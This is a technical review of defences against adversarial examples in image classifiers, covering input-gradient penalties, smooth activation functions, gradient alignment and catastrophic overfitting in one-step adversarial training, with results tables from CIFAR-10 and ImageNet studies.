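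Smoothed labels can also come from a second network. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) describes a common version, in which the network being trained must match both the correct label and a teacher network's probabilities on attacked images. Such labels raise peak robustness and reduce robust overfitting, the loss of robustness on test images late in adversarial training. Unlike uniform smoothing, they keep information about which wrong classes an image resembles. Seguin and colleagues had to preserve the same information for a copied network to inherit robustness.

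## How well does penalising the input gradient work?

The penalties in the previous section act on the logits and affect the gradients only indirectly, with the help of noise. A more direct approach is to add the size of the input gradient to the training loss. In theory, this should have much the same effect as adversarial training with less computation. For years it worked much less well than adversarial training, but in 2024 a gradient penalty came within five percentage points of it on ImageNet.

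### The link to adversarial training

Close to an image x, the loss behaves roughly like its first-order approximation, L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ · ∇L(x). As in the derivation of ε_L, the most an attacker can get from the second term is ε times the dual norm of the gradient, so

max over allowed δ of L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ε‖∇L(x)‖_q

Adversarial training minimises the left-hand side. The right-hand side is the ordinary loss plus a gradient penalty, which can be computed without an attack. For an ℓ∞ budget, the penalty is the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient, and the maximising perturbation is the FGSM step. Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018), in *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust*, derive this for any norm and treat one-step adversarial training as a form of gradient regularisation. The approximation has an error of order ε², so doubling a small budget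 roughly quadruples the error.

The weight on the penalty depends on the training method. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) analyses training that averages the loss on clean and attacked images, as Goodfellow and colleagues did. Averaging halves the weight from ε to ε/2.

Many papers penalise the squared norm instead. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, show that this corresponds to an attacker with no fixed budget, whose gain is reduced according to the size of the perturbation. Suppose a perturbation of size r reduces the gain by r²/(2c), for some constant c. Under the linear approximation, the attacker's net gain is r‖∇L‖ − r²/(2c), which is largest at r = c‖∇L‖, where it equals (c/2)‖∇L‖². This attacker makes bigger changes to images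 where the loss is steep, so the squared penalty concentrates on those images.

### Double backpropagation

Drucker and LeCun proposed penalising the input gradient in 1991, long before researchers worried about adversarial examples in deep networks. They called the method double backpropagation and intended it to improve generalisation.

Ordinary training runs a batch of images forward to compute the loss, then backward to compute its gradient with respect to the weights. With a gradient penalty, the first backward pass goes all the way to the pixels to compute ∇L, the gradient of the loss with respect to them. The norm of ∇L is added to the loss, and a second backward pass differentiates the total with respect to the weights. Because the norm depends on the first backward pass, the second has to go back through that pass as well as the forward one.

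*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) counts two network passes per batch for ordinary training, five with a gradient penalty, and eight for adversarial training with three PGD steps. On the same eight GPUs, a batch took 0.75, 1.85 and 2.94 seconds respectively. A batch with the penalty therefore takes about two and a half times as long as one in ordinary training, and 63% as long as one in adversarial training. The penalty would save more time compared with the seven or ten PGD steps that many recipes use.

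Finlay and Oberman avoid double backpropagation with a finite difference:

‖∇L(x)‖₂² ≈ ((L(x + hd) − L(x))/h)²

Here d is the gradient direction scaled to unit length, and h is a small step, 0.01 in their experiments. They treat d as a constant when updating the weights, so two ordinary rounds of backpropagation are enough. For CIFAR-10 networks this was roughly 50% faster than double backpropagation. It also slightly changes what the penalty measures. The fraction is the average slope between x and x + hd, so reducing it also discourages the loss from bending upwards just beyond the image. (CURE penalises that bend explicitly.)

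### Loss gradients and logit gradients

Most gradient penalties act on the gradient of the loss, whereas ε_L depends on the gradients of the logits. The chain rule connects them. Cross-entropy is −z_y + log Σ exp(z_k), and the derivative of the logarithm with respect to z_k is p_k, so

∇L = Σ p_k∇z_k − ∇z_y = Σ over k ≠ y of p_k(∇z_k − ∇z_y)

The last step works because the probabilities add up to 1. (Simon-Gabriel and colleagues print the formula with the opposite sign, which doesn't affect the norm.)

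The loss gradient weights each rival's gradient difference by the probability that the network gives that rival. By the triangle inequality, its norm is at most 1 − p_y times the norm of the largest gradient difference. So when p_y is close enough to 1, the loss gradient is tiny even if the logits are steep, as in the earlier example of rescaled logits.

The two-class networks from earlier sections show how misleading this can be. In the table, their logits are assumed to be exactly linear and the budget is 8/255.

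| | Moderate network | Confident network |
|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | 3 | 10 |
| ℓ1 gradient gap | 60 | 600 |
| ε_L | 0.05 | 0.017 |
| Rival's probability | 4.7% | 0.0045% |
| ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient | 2.8 | 0.027 |
| Attacked loss, by the first-order formula | 0.14 | 0.0009 |
| Attacked loss, actual | 0.28 | 8.8 |

The loss-gradient penalty is about a hundred times smaller for the confident network, although an attacker can flip that network's prediction with a third of the perturbation the other network requires. The first-order formula gives too low a value for both networks because cross-entropy curves upwards as the margin shrinks, and for the confident network the value is too low by a factor of almost ten thousand.

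This happens in real networks too. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attacked an ordinary ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. Ten-step PGD reduced its accuracy to 0.25%, failing on only a few of the images the network had classified correctly. The loss gradients at those images had an average ℓ1 norm of 0.030, compared with 3,021 where the attack succeeded. AutoAttack then reduced the accuracy to 0.00%, so the small gradients did not indicate robustness. They were most likely small because the network was nearly certain of its predictions on those images.

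A network could therefore reduce the gradient penalty by becoming more confident, without becoming more robust. Misclassified images limit this, because the rival class has a probability close to 1 on them, so scaling up the logits increases both the loss and its gradient. The limit disappears once the network classifies every training image correctly, unless label smoothing or something similar keeps its confidence down. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that, after the early part of training, gradient norms fell steadily on training images and rose on test images. A network that became overconfident by overfitting would produce this pattern, though that may not be the only cause.

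Hein and Andriushchenko proposed penalising the logit gradients directly, with a cross-Lipschitz penalty that averages ‖∇z_h − ∇z_k‖₂² over all pairs of classes. A network can't reduce this penalty just by becoming more confident, and scaling up the logits increases it. But it treats all pairs alike, and with ten classes 36 of the 45 pairs don't involve the correct class. In experiments by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, strong loss-gradient penalties gave a much better trade-off between accuracy and robustness than strong cross-Lipschitz ones. They note that the loss gradient puts weight only on classes with a non-negligible probability, which are the ones an attacker is most likely to reach.

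Jacobian penalties, which Jakubovitz and Giryes applied to adversarial robustness in 2018, add up the squared gradients of all the network's outputs. Computing these exactly takes a separate backward pass for each class, whereas the loss gradient takes only one. Researchers still use such penalties for related purposes. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) lists one as a way to stabilise attributions (maps of the pixels that influenced a prediction) but warns of its "substantial computational cost".

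### Why the method looked inferior

In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, SVHN and notMNIST (letters in different fonts) with a squared ℓ2 penalty on the input gradient. Against FGSM examples made for other networks, the penalised networks did about as well as adversarially trained ones at small perturbation sizes and generally better at large ones. The method was much less impressive against examples made for the penalised networks themselves, which Ross and Doshi-Velez acknowledge "seem vulnerable to white-box attacks". Those examples also fooled every other network they tested. They had chosen the penalty's weight by its performance against examples made for other networks, but an attacker with access to the penalised network can make examples for it directly.

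Simon-Gabriel and colleagues compared the methods more directly by training small CIFAR-10 networks with ℓ1 and ℓ2 gradient penalties, one-step adversarial training and seven-step PGD training, each at many strengths. All four produced nearly the same trade-off between clean accuracy and vulnerability, as the first-order equivalence predicts. The ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties were also interchangeable after rescaling, because the two norms rose and fell together across the networks. But the attacks changed each pixel value by at most 0.5% of its range, or about 1.3/255, which is a sixth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget. A first-order approximation should work best for such small perturbations.

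Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also prove that, for most standard ReLU networks with random initial weights and no penalty, the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient grows with the square root of the number of pixel values. With 64 times as many pixels, the initial gradient norm is eight times as large. Goodfellow and colleagues had expected the norm to grow in direct proportion to the number of pixel values, but standard initialisation gives smaller weights to units with more inputs, which partly offsets the growth. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 256 pixels a side, the square-root growth persisted after ordinary training, but strong PGD training eventually removed it.

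Finlay and Oberman's results with a squared ℓ1 penalty on CIFAR-10 show the weakness at larger budgets. They attacked 1,000 images with four methods, including one that needs no gradients, and kept the most successful perturbation for each image.

| Training | Clean accuracy | At 2/255 | At 8/255 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.64% | 29.18% | 1.06% | 2.1 hours |
| Gradient penalty, weight 0.1 | 93.55% | 75.08% | 29.59% | 5.2 hours |
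| Gradient penalty, weight 1 | 90.98% | 81.53% | 41.31% | 5.2 hours |
| Adversarial, budget 2/255 | 93.83% | 83.20% | 46.10% | 10.8 hours |
| Adversarial, budget 8/255 | 83.67% | 77.14% | 53.98% | 12.1 hours |

Finlay and Oberman describe adversarial training as about 5% more robust than their best networks. The lead was under two points at 2/255 but almost 13 at 8/255. The penalised network had much better clean accuracy than the network adversarially trained at 8/255 and took less than half as long to train. However, adversarial training at 2/255 beat it on every accuracy measure, so clean accuracy can't explain the whole difference.

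On ImageNet, Finlay and Oberman's squared ℓ2 penalty added only about two-thirds to the training time. The correct class was among the network's top five guesses for 47% of images under ℓ∞ attacks of size 2/255, but for 4% at 8/255. An ℓ2 penalty is not the natural match for ℓ∞ attacks, and they had no adversarially trained ImageNet network to compare it with because training one would have taken too long.

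Gradient masking had also made researchers distrust small gradients. By 2019, they had broken several defences that worked by shrinking or hiding gradients, and Finlay and Oberman write that researchers greeted new ones "with a healthy dose of skepticism". Penalising the input gradient resembled these defences and gave less robustness than adversarial training, so speed was almost its only advantage.

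### The 2024 ImageNet results

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues returned to the simplest form of the penalty. Their training loss is

0.8 · L(x) + 1.2 · (ε/σ) · ‖∇L(x)‖₁

with ε = 4/255. Dividing by σ = 0.225, the standard deviation of the pixel values, converts the budget to the scale on which the network receives its inputs. Relative to the ordinary loss, the penalty has one and a half times the weight that the first-order equivalence prescribes. It uses only clean training images, with the usual augmentations and no adversarial perturbations.

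They applied it to Swin-B, a mid-sized vision transformer, starting from a network that someone had already trained in the ordinary way and continuing for 100 epochs. The adversarially trained network used the best published recipe for ImageNet, with three PGD steps. These are the accuracies under AutoAttack:

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
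| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

At 4/255, the penalty achieved 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training, with slightly higher clean accuracy and five network passes per batch instead of eight. At 1/255, their robust accuracies differed by less than half a percentage point. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues note that the adversarially trained network was trained for 4/255, so one trained for a smaller budget might have a bigger lead at 1/255.

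A heavier penalty (weights of 0.6 and 1.4) and another 30 epochs of training narrowed the gap further. Robust accuracy rose to 52.48%, while clean accuracy fell by about 1.5 points. Under 100-step PGD with budgets up to 32/255, adversarial training's lead grew with the budget but stayed below ten points.

The method also worked on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with a small ResNet. The penalised network had 39.60% accuracy under AutoAttack and 77.74% on clean images, compared with 42.05% and 69.81% for the adversarially trained network. Both robust accuracies are low for CIFAR-10, where the published TRADES network reaches 53%, so the ImageNet comparison is the more demanding test.

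### Checks for gradient masking

A penalty that shrinks the loss gradient could easily mislead an attack that follows the loss gradient. AutoAttack is a reasonable defence against this error, since it doesn't rely on that gradient alone. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran several further checks on the Swin-B network:

- Doubling the number of iterations in every part of AutoAttack except Square Attack flipped only another 0.02% of images.
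- Adding two more attacks, one with a different loss and one that searches for the nearest boundary, flipped another 0.08%.
- Adversarial examples made for the adversarially trained network left 63.59% accuracy, whereas 100-step PGD on the penalised network itself left about 54%.
- Accuracy fell smoothly towards zero as the budget grew.

The transfer test is especially reassuring because the network's own gradients gave the attacker better directions than another network's did, whereas the label-smoothed network of Fu and colleagues failed a similar test badly. Accuracy under PGD and AutoAttack also differs by only about two and a half points. These results don't prove that the network is robust, but it has passed the tests that exposed logit squeezing and label smoothing.

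### Smooth activations

The formula was not new, so Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues investigated why it worked so much better than before. They suspected the activation function. Earlier studies had mostly used ReLUs, while Swin transformers use GELU, a smooth function with a similar shape. GELU is u · Φ(u), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. SiLU, another smooth alternative, is u/(1 + e^(−u)).

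To test this, they took a ResNet-50 and replaced its ReLUs with GELUs or SiLUs. The swap destroyed the network's accuracy, so they retrained each version, including the unmodified one, for three epochs. They then trained copies for 50 epochs with each method and measured accuracy under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 4/255.

| Activation | Gradient penalty: clean | Gradient penalty: robust | Adversarial: clean | Adversarial: robust |
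|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Switching from ReLU to GELU raised robust accuracy by one point with adversarial training and by 23 points with the gradient penalty. With ReLUs, the penalised network barely learned to classify clean images.

The mathematics of the penalty suggests why. A hidden unit with input u and activation function s contributes to the logit gradients in proportion to the slope s′(u). To shrink those gradients by adjusting the slope, training needs the second derivative s″(u), which determines how the slope responds to a change in the weights. A ReLU's slope is either 0 or 1, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it doesn't exist. Training can still reduce the penalty by making weights smaller or by raising the network's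 confidence, but the penalty's gradient gives no information about which units to switch on or off. When an update does push a unit across the kink, the logit gradients jump by an amount that wasn't included in calculating the update.

Smooth activations also make the gradient at the image a better guide to how the loss changes nearby. A ReLU with an input of −0.01 adds nothing to the gradient, even though a tiny change to the image could switch it on. A GELU with the same input has a slope of 0.49. A penalty at the clean image therefore acts on units that an attacker could activate, which it would miss in a ReLU network. Finlay and Oberman warned in 2019 that the loss of a ReLU network can rise rapidly near an image even when its gradient there is small.

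The collapse in clean accuracy suggests that the training problem was the main one in this experiment, since a network with misleading gradients could still have classified clean images well. Gradient penalties can still be useful with ReLUs. Finlay and Oberman got their 41.31% on CIFAR-10 with a ReLU network, perhaps because their finite difference compares the loss at two separate points and can detect a kink between them.

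Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that even smooth networks collapsed unless they were trained with an adaptive optimiser such as Adam and a very low initial learning rate, because the gradient norm changes drastically early in training. They suggest that this may also have held back earlier studies.

### Where the remaining gap comes from

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues report that, at clean images, the penalised and adversarially trained Swin-B networks both have an average ℓ2 gradient norm of 0.31, compared with 28.7 for the ordinary network. The curvature of the loss is also nearly the same, at 0.79 for the penalised network and 0.75 for the adversarially trained one, against about a million for the ordinary network. Unlike CURE and LLR, the penalty has no term for curvature, yet it reduced curvature at these images about as much as adversarial training did.

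Along the path from a clean image to its attacked version, the gradient, curvature and loss all rose faster in the penalised network than in the adversarially trained one. At random points within the budget, the penalised network's loss also departed from a straight line about twice as much on average. The gap in robust accuracy therefore widens as the budget grows, because the penalty controls the slope at the points where it is applied, while PGD training controls the loss along the attacker's whole path. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had already found the same pattern in small CIFAR-10 networks, where gradients at the images were on average half as large as those around them.

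Applying the penalty to attacked images would address this, but training would again require running the attack. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained the adversarially trained network for one more epoch, applying the penalty to PGD examples. Robust accuracy was 56.49%, slightly above the 56.12% of adversarial training alone. Adding random noise to the images gave 52.04%, compared with 51.66% without noise in the same experiment.

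The first-order equivalence is also less reliable for one-step adversarial training than the algebra suggests. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin-B with FGSM from random starting points, and it suffered catastrophic overfitting. At epoch 57 it had 52% accuracy under FGSM but 9.78% under 100-step PGD. Training with the gradient penalty showed no such collapse. FGSM training uses the loss at one point near the edge of the perturbation budget, so a network can learn to lower the loss there while leaving it high between that point and the original image. The penalty applies to the slope at the image itself, so the network cannot reduce it in this way.

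The penalty that Johnson and Rim tested on MNIST takes about as much computation as 2.8 PGD steps. It too roughly matched three-step PGD training for small perturbations, up to 2% of the image's ℓ2 norm, but did worse on larger ones.

### How sharply should an activation bend?

If smooth activations help, it is natural to ask how smooth they should be. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, studied this for adversarial training. They used a family of functions with an adjustable bend. The simplest member is

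s(u) = (1/α) · log(1 + e^(αu))

which approaches a ReLU as α grows. Its second derivative peaks at u = 0 with a value of α/4, so α sets how sharp the corner is.

Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was highest when the activation function's maximum second derivative was between about 4 and 10. This held on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, for two network sizes and three variants of adversarial training. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the best activation function had a maximum of 7 and kept 54.79% accuracy, compared with 51.69% for GELU, whose maximum is about 0.8, and 51.37% for ReLU. Yu and colleagues trained each setting only once, so small differences between neighbouring settings could be chance, but the rise and fall in accuracy across the whole range is consistent.

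They explain this by the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights. They show that an activation's second derivative enters the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight, which measure how sharply the loss rises when a weight changes. Other work has linked minima that are flat in this sense to better robustness on new images. In ordinarily trained networks, their measure of this sharpness was lowest for the same range of 4 to 10. Activations with less bend also made the network too close to linear to classify clean images well. The curvature in CURE and the gap analysis above instead describes how the loss changes when the image changes.

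The range therefore doesn't explain why GELU makes gradient penalties work so much better. GELU lies well below the range, yet it improved the penalised ResNet-50 by 23 points. Under adversarial training, by contrast, GELU and ReLU are nearly equal in both papers. The papers' results differ for SiLU, which Yu and colleagues call Swish. It was about three points worse than ReLU in their adversarial training on CIFAR-10, but almost two points better in the ImageNet experiment of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues. For a gradient penalty, having a usable second derivative at all seems to be the important property. A sharper but still smooth corner might improve the penalty further, or it might bring back some of ReLU's training problems.

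## What does aligning gradients achieve?

We can reduce the denominator of ε_L either by shrinking the gradients or by aligning the gradients of the correct logit and its rival so that they largely cancel. Some researchers instead use "gradient alignment" to mean that the loss gradient keeps its direction from one point within the perturbation budget to another. Others mean that a gradient resembles the image, or the parts of it that a person would consider important.

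Only alignment between the gradients of different classes appears in the formula for ε_L. Alignment between gradients at nearby points determines how well a one-step attack works, so it matters mainly for fast adversarial training. Gradients of robust networks often align with the image, but it is less clear whether this alignment causes robustness or results from it.

### Alignment between classes

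The cross-Lipschitz penalty of Hein and Andriushchenko acts directly on the gradient gaps. For n training images and K classes, it is

Ω = (1/(nK²)) Σ_i Σ_l Σ_m ‖∇z_l(x_i) − ∇z_m(x_i)‖₂²

Training minimises the cross-entropy plus λΩ, so one term raises the margins and the other shrinks the gaps. Expanding the squares gives a simpler form. For a single image, the penalty equals

(2/K) Σ_l ‖∇z_l − ḡ‖₂²

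where ḡ is the average of the K logit gradients. A network can lower this by shortening its gradients or by making them more alike.

Hein and Andriushchenko compared the penalty with weight decay and dropout, two standard regularisers, in networks with one hidden layer. On MNIST, the penalty increased both the distance at which their attack succeeded and the distance within which they could guarantee an unchanged prediction, with similar or better test error. On CIFAR-10 with augmented training images, the penalty did well under attack, but the guarantees were not significantly better. On German traffic signs, dropout did about as well under attack as the penalty and was significantly more accurate on clean images.

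The largest gain came from a 32-layer network on CIFAR-10. The attack needed ℓ2 perturbations two to three times as large to change its predictions as it did when the network was trained with weight decay or dropout. Clean accuracy was slightly worse, and computing the input gradients made training ten times slower.

This result is less certain than the one on MNIST, because Hein and Andriushchenko had no robustness guarantees for the deep network and tested it only with their own attack. The attack follows a linear approximation to the logits and then searches for the decision boundary. If the gradients change quickly, it can miss adversarial examples that are much closer to the input. They could not have used AutoAttack, which came out three years later.

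### The same classifier can have any cosine

Adding the same function g(x) to every logit changes each logit gradient by the same vector, ∇g, so the differences between the gradients stay the same. The softmax probabilities don't change either, because the factor exp(g) cancels. The predictions, the loss, the loss gradient and ε_L therefore stay the same. The cross-Lipschitz penalty is also unchanged, and Hein and Andriushchenko present this invariance as an advantage over methods that limit the network's overall Lipschitz constant.

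The cosine between two logit gradients has no such protection. Take the earlier example of two gradients of length 5 at right angles, for an input with just two pixel values, x₁ and x₂:

| Added to every logit | Correct logit's gradient | Rival logit's gradient | Cosine | ℓ2 gradient gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (5, 0) | (0, 5) | 0 | 7.07 |
| 20x₁ + 20x₂ | (25, 20) | (20, 25) | 0.98 | 7.07 |
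| −2.5x₁ − 2.5x₂ | (2.5, −2.5) | (−2.5, 2.5) | −1 | 7.07 |

All three rows describe the same classifier, with the same robustness. In the earlier calculation, a cosine of 0.9 tripled the estimated distance to the boundary, but only because both gradients kept their length of 5. In the second row here, the gradients grow to a length of 32 as they align, and the gap does not change. Robustness therefore can't be inferred from the cosine alone. If the lengths are also known, the gap can be calculated and used instead of the cosine.

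Subtracting the average logit from every logit removes the ambiguity, because the gradients then add up to zero. If they have the same length, the average cosine between pairs of classes is −1/(K − 1) for K classes, or −0.11 for ten. So when gradients have similar lengths, a high average coherence over all pairs must come from the part that the logits share, which has no effect on the classifier. The slight rise in coherence that Shafahi and colleagues measured after adversarial training may also come from this shared part.

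It could also explain part of the difference between the two logit penalties. Label smoothing, the one that improved the alignment, does not penalise the shared function, whereas logit squeezing does.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, used this freedom to question saliency maps, which display a logit's gradient as a picture of what influenced the prediction. A suitable g can make the gradients look like almost anything without changing the classifier. A logit gradient that looks like the object in the photograph is therefore weak evidence about how the network classifies it.

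### How one-step training collapses

Fast adversarial training replaces the many steps of PGD with a single FGSM step. It can work well for many epochs before catastrophic overfitting destroys the model's robustness to PGD. Accuracy under FGSM stays high and can even exceed clean accuracy.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a ResNet-18's weights every 100 batches during FGSM training on CIFAR-10 to record the collapse. The table compares the last set of weights saved before the collapse with the next set saved.

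| | Before | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under 10-step PGD | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine between the training attack's direction and PGD's | 0.82 | 0.00 |

After the collapse, the training attack moves images at right angles to the direction that PGD finds. The training attack no longer works, so the network is in effect training on clean images, and clean accuracy rises. Three-step PGD, a slightly stronger attack, doesn't expose the problem, because accuracy under it rose to 86%.

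The cosine, measured every 50 batches, fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before robustness disappeared, so its fall was a short warning. Images with smaller logit margins beforehand tended to fail earlier.

*SORA* reports that after a network trained with FGSM at 8/255 had collapsed, its accuracy under FGSM stayed high at a step of 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. The network resisted perturbations of about the same size as those in training but not smaller ones, which the paper calls epsilon overfitting.

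### GradAlign

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tried to prevent the collapse by keeping the gradient's direction constant within the budget. Their regulariser, GradAlign, adds

λ · (1 − cos(∇L(x), ∇L(x + η)))

to the loss on the FGSM examples. Here η is random noise that changes each pixel value by up to ε. According to *SORA*, the recommended weight λ for CIFAR-10 is 0.2.

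An argument by Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, shows why this helps. If the loss is convex within an ℓ2 budget, the worst perturbation satisfies

δ = ε · ∇L(x + δ) / ‖∇L(x + δ)‖₂

so it points along the gradient at the place where it ends. An attacker can try to solve this by starting with δ = 0 and repeatedly putting the latest δ into the right-hand side. The first round is the ordinary one-step attack. If the gradient has the same direction at the new point, the second round returns the same δ and the search is over. GradAlign therefore makes a one-step attack good enough to train against. The robustness still comes from the adversarial training.

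A model can have this kind of alignment and almost no robustness. In the logistic regression model of Goodfellow and colleagues, the loss gradient for a given digit is always a multiple of the weight vector. Its direction never changes, so GradAlign's penalty would be zero, yet the model misclassified 99% of FGSM examples.

The cosine also doesn't measure changes in the gradient's length. If the gradient grows on the way to the boundary but keeps its direction, the cosine stays at 1 and ε_L is still too high.

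GradAlign is also slow because training has to differentiate two input gradients with respect to the weights. In a later revision of their paper, Mehouachi and Jabari compare their method with published results from a 2026 benchmark by Pan and Yao. All the networks are ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Time relative to FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
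| FGSM | 69.17% | 37.28% | 1.00 |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 47.77% | 0.97 |
| GradAlign | 79.39% | 47.99% | 2.81 |
| Adaptive norm | 82.18% | 46.77% | 1.02 |
| Adaptive norm, noisy start and consistency term | 78.23% | 49.62% | 1.42 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36% | 50.49% | 3.52 |

N-FGSM adds random noise of up to twice the perturbation budget before the FGSM step and doesn't clip the result back into the budget. It was as robust as GradAlign, within the variation between runs, and took about a third of the time. FGSM's score of 37.28% doesn't show the collapse because the benchmark tests the checkpoint that did best under PGD on validation images, not the final one. PGD training came first only with weight averaging, and scored 44.33% without it.

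### Changing the norm of the training attack

The original comparison by Mehouachi and Jabari shows the collapse more clearly. They trained a larger network on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs and measured its accuracy under AutoAttack at the same budget as in training. RS-FGSM starts from random noise within the budget and clips the final perturbation.

| Budget | FGSM | RS-FGSM | N-FGSM | Adaptive norm |
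|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 61.58% | 54.85% | 59.81% | 62.12% |
| 8/255 | 0.00% | 35.77% | 41.65% | 42.43% |
| 12/255 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 30.17% | 32.13% |
| 16/255 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 22.50% | 25.89% |

Plain FGSM training was nearly as good as any of the alternatives at 4/255. At 8/255 it had no robustness, although its clean accuracy of 84.89% was the highest of the four methods.

The RS-FGSM result at 8/255 is doubtful. Another table in the same paper gives the method 0.00% accuracy under 50-step PGD at this budget, and a network that PGD always fools can't have 35.77% accuracy under AutoAttack. The two tables must come from different training runs. RS-FGSM may be close to collapse at 8/255, so that some runs fail and others don't. The benchmark results support this explanation, with a standard deviation of more than five points between runs.

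The adaptive method starts from the observation that FGSM training collapses under ℓ∞ budgets but not under ℓ2 ones. An FGSM step changes every pixel value by the full budget, even if only a few of them affect the loss much. Mehouachi and Jabari measure this mismatch with a participation ratio,

PR₁ = (‖∇L‖₁ / ‖∇L‖₂)²

which is roughly the number of pixel values that contribute to the gradient. In d dimensions, the cosine between the FGSM step and the gradient itself is √(PR₁/d). If all 3,072 entries of a CIFAR-10 gradient have the same size, the cosine is 1. If only 31 entries matter, and matter equally, it is 0.1, and the signs of negligible gradient entries determine nearly all of the perturbation. The participation ratio dropped sharply as catastrophic overfitting began.

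Their training attack interpolates between the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ steps:

δ = ε · sign(∇L) · (|∇L| / ‖∇L‖_q)^(q−1)

with the power and the product taken entry by entry, and 1/p + 1/q = 1. For p = 2 this is a step along the gradient, and as p grows it approaches FGSM. No fixed p worked well. Values of 2 or 4 prevented the collapse but left only 20% to 40% accuracy under PGD, while values of 32 or more generally ended in collapse. The adaptive version chooses p separately for each image, and uses a lower value when the gradient is concentrated in a few entries.

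The adaptive norm also helped on ImageNet at a perturbation size of 6/255, where accuracy under 50-step PGD was 19.79%, compared with 17.12% for N-FGSM and 0.08% for plain FGSM.

The method can still collapse, as it did late in training on CIFAR-100 with the setting that worked for CIFAR-10. The version with a noisy start and a consistency term, which penalises differences between the logits before and after the attack step, trained stably on both datasets. Replacing its adaptive step with an FGSM step led to collapse in one of three runs.

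### Adapting the step size

*SORA* keeps the sign of the gradient but changes how far the attack moves. It monitors perturbation alignment (PertAlign), the cosine between the loss gradients at the start and end of the attack step. Ordinary one-step training already computes the first gradient to create the attack. The second needs only a slight extension of the backward pass that updates the weights, so the measurement adds almost no computation.

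For a small step of size α in direction v, the paper derives

1 − PertAlign ≈ (α²/2) · ‖h_⊥‖²

where h is Hv/‖∇L‖, H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and h_⊥ is the part of h at right angles to the gradient. The formula confirms that the cosine registers only the turning of the gradient, not its growth. It also explains how PertAlign differs from GradAlign, which compares gradients along a random direction. PertAlign looks along the attack, where the loss usually curves most.

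In one CIFAR-10 run, both measures began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged.

GradAlign forces the network to keep its gradients aligned. SORA uses the gradients to choose a better attack and leaves the network free. Let s be the sign of the gradient before the step and ∇L′ the gradient after it. The step size is

α* = α₀ / (1 − s · ∇L′/‖∇L‖₁)

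up to a maximum of twice the budget, with α₀ = 0.02. The fraction s · ∇L′/‖∇L‖₁ compares the slope of the loss after the step with the slope before it. If the slope has halved, α* is 0.04, or about 10/255. If it has reversed, so that the attack has gone past a peak, α* is only 0.01. When the slope hasn't fallen at all, the method takes the largest step.

To avoid extra computation, SORA uses a running average of this fraction from earlier batches. It then draws the step for each pixel value at random between 0 and α*, so the network can't adapt to a single perturbation size.

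The benefit depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, the method used the maximum step almost throughout, so it adapted little. On PathMNIST, a set of small medical images, it kept 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 1.90% for N-FGSM. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the scores were 18.56% and 15.52%, respectively.

The PathMNIST comparison used the settings recommended for each competing method, mostly from work on other datasets. A search for better settings found none that worked well on PathMNIST without a significant loss elsewhere. In the paper's ablation, removing the adaptive step size had the largest effect, cutting PathMNIST accuracy under 10-step PGD from 45.56% to 17.23%.

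### Why training does not recover

Losing gradient alignment explains why the training attack stops working, but not why training fails to correct the problem. Pan kept a running average of recent weights, which stayed robust while the current weights collapsed. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but destroyed 69% to 77% of the robustness. Because the loss is nearly flat along that line, it gives training almost no push back toward the robust weights.

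This fits the alignment account. The training loss is the loss under the one-step attack, and it can stay flat only because that attack no longer finds adversarial examples.

Pan's remedy for collapse is to reset the weights to their running average whenever validation accuracy under PGD falls more than eight points below its best value. The underlying training method also penalises differences between the logits for clean and attacked inputs, much like adversarial logit pairing. On CIFAR-10, two of four runs collapsed without the reset and none did with it. Average accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.45%, about two and a half points above GradAlign in the same benchmark and level with weight-averaged PGD training.

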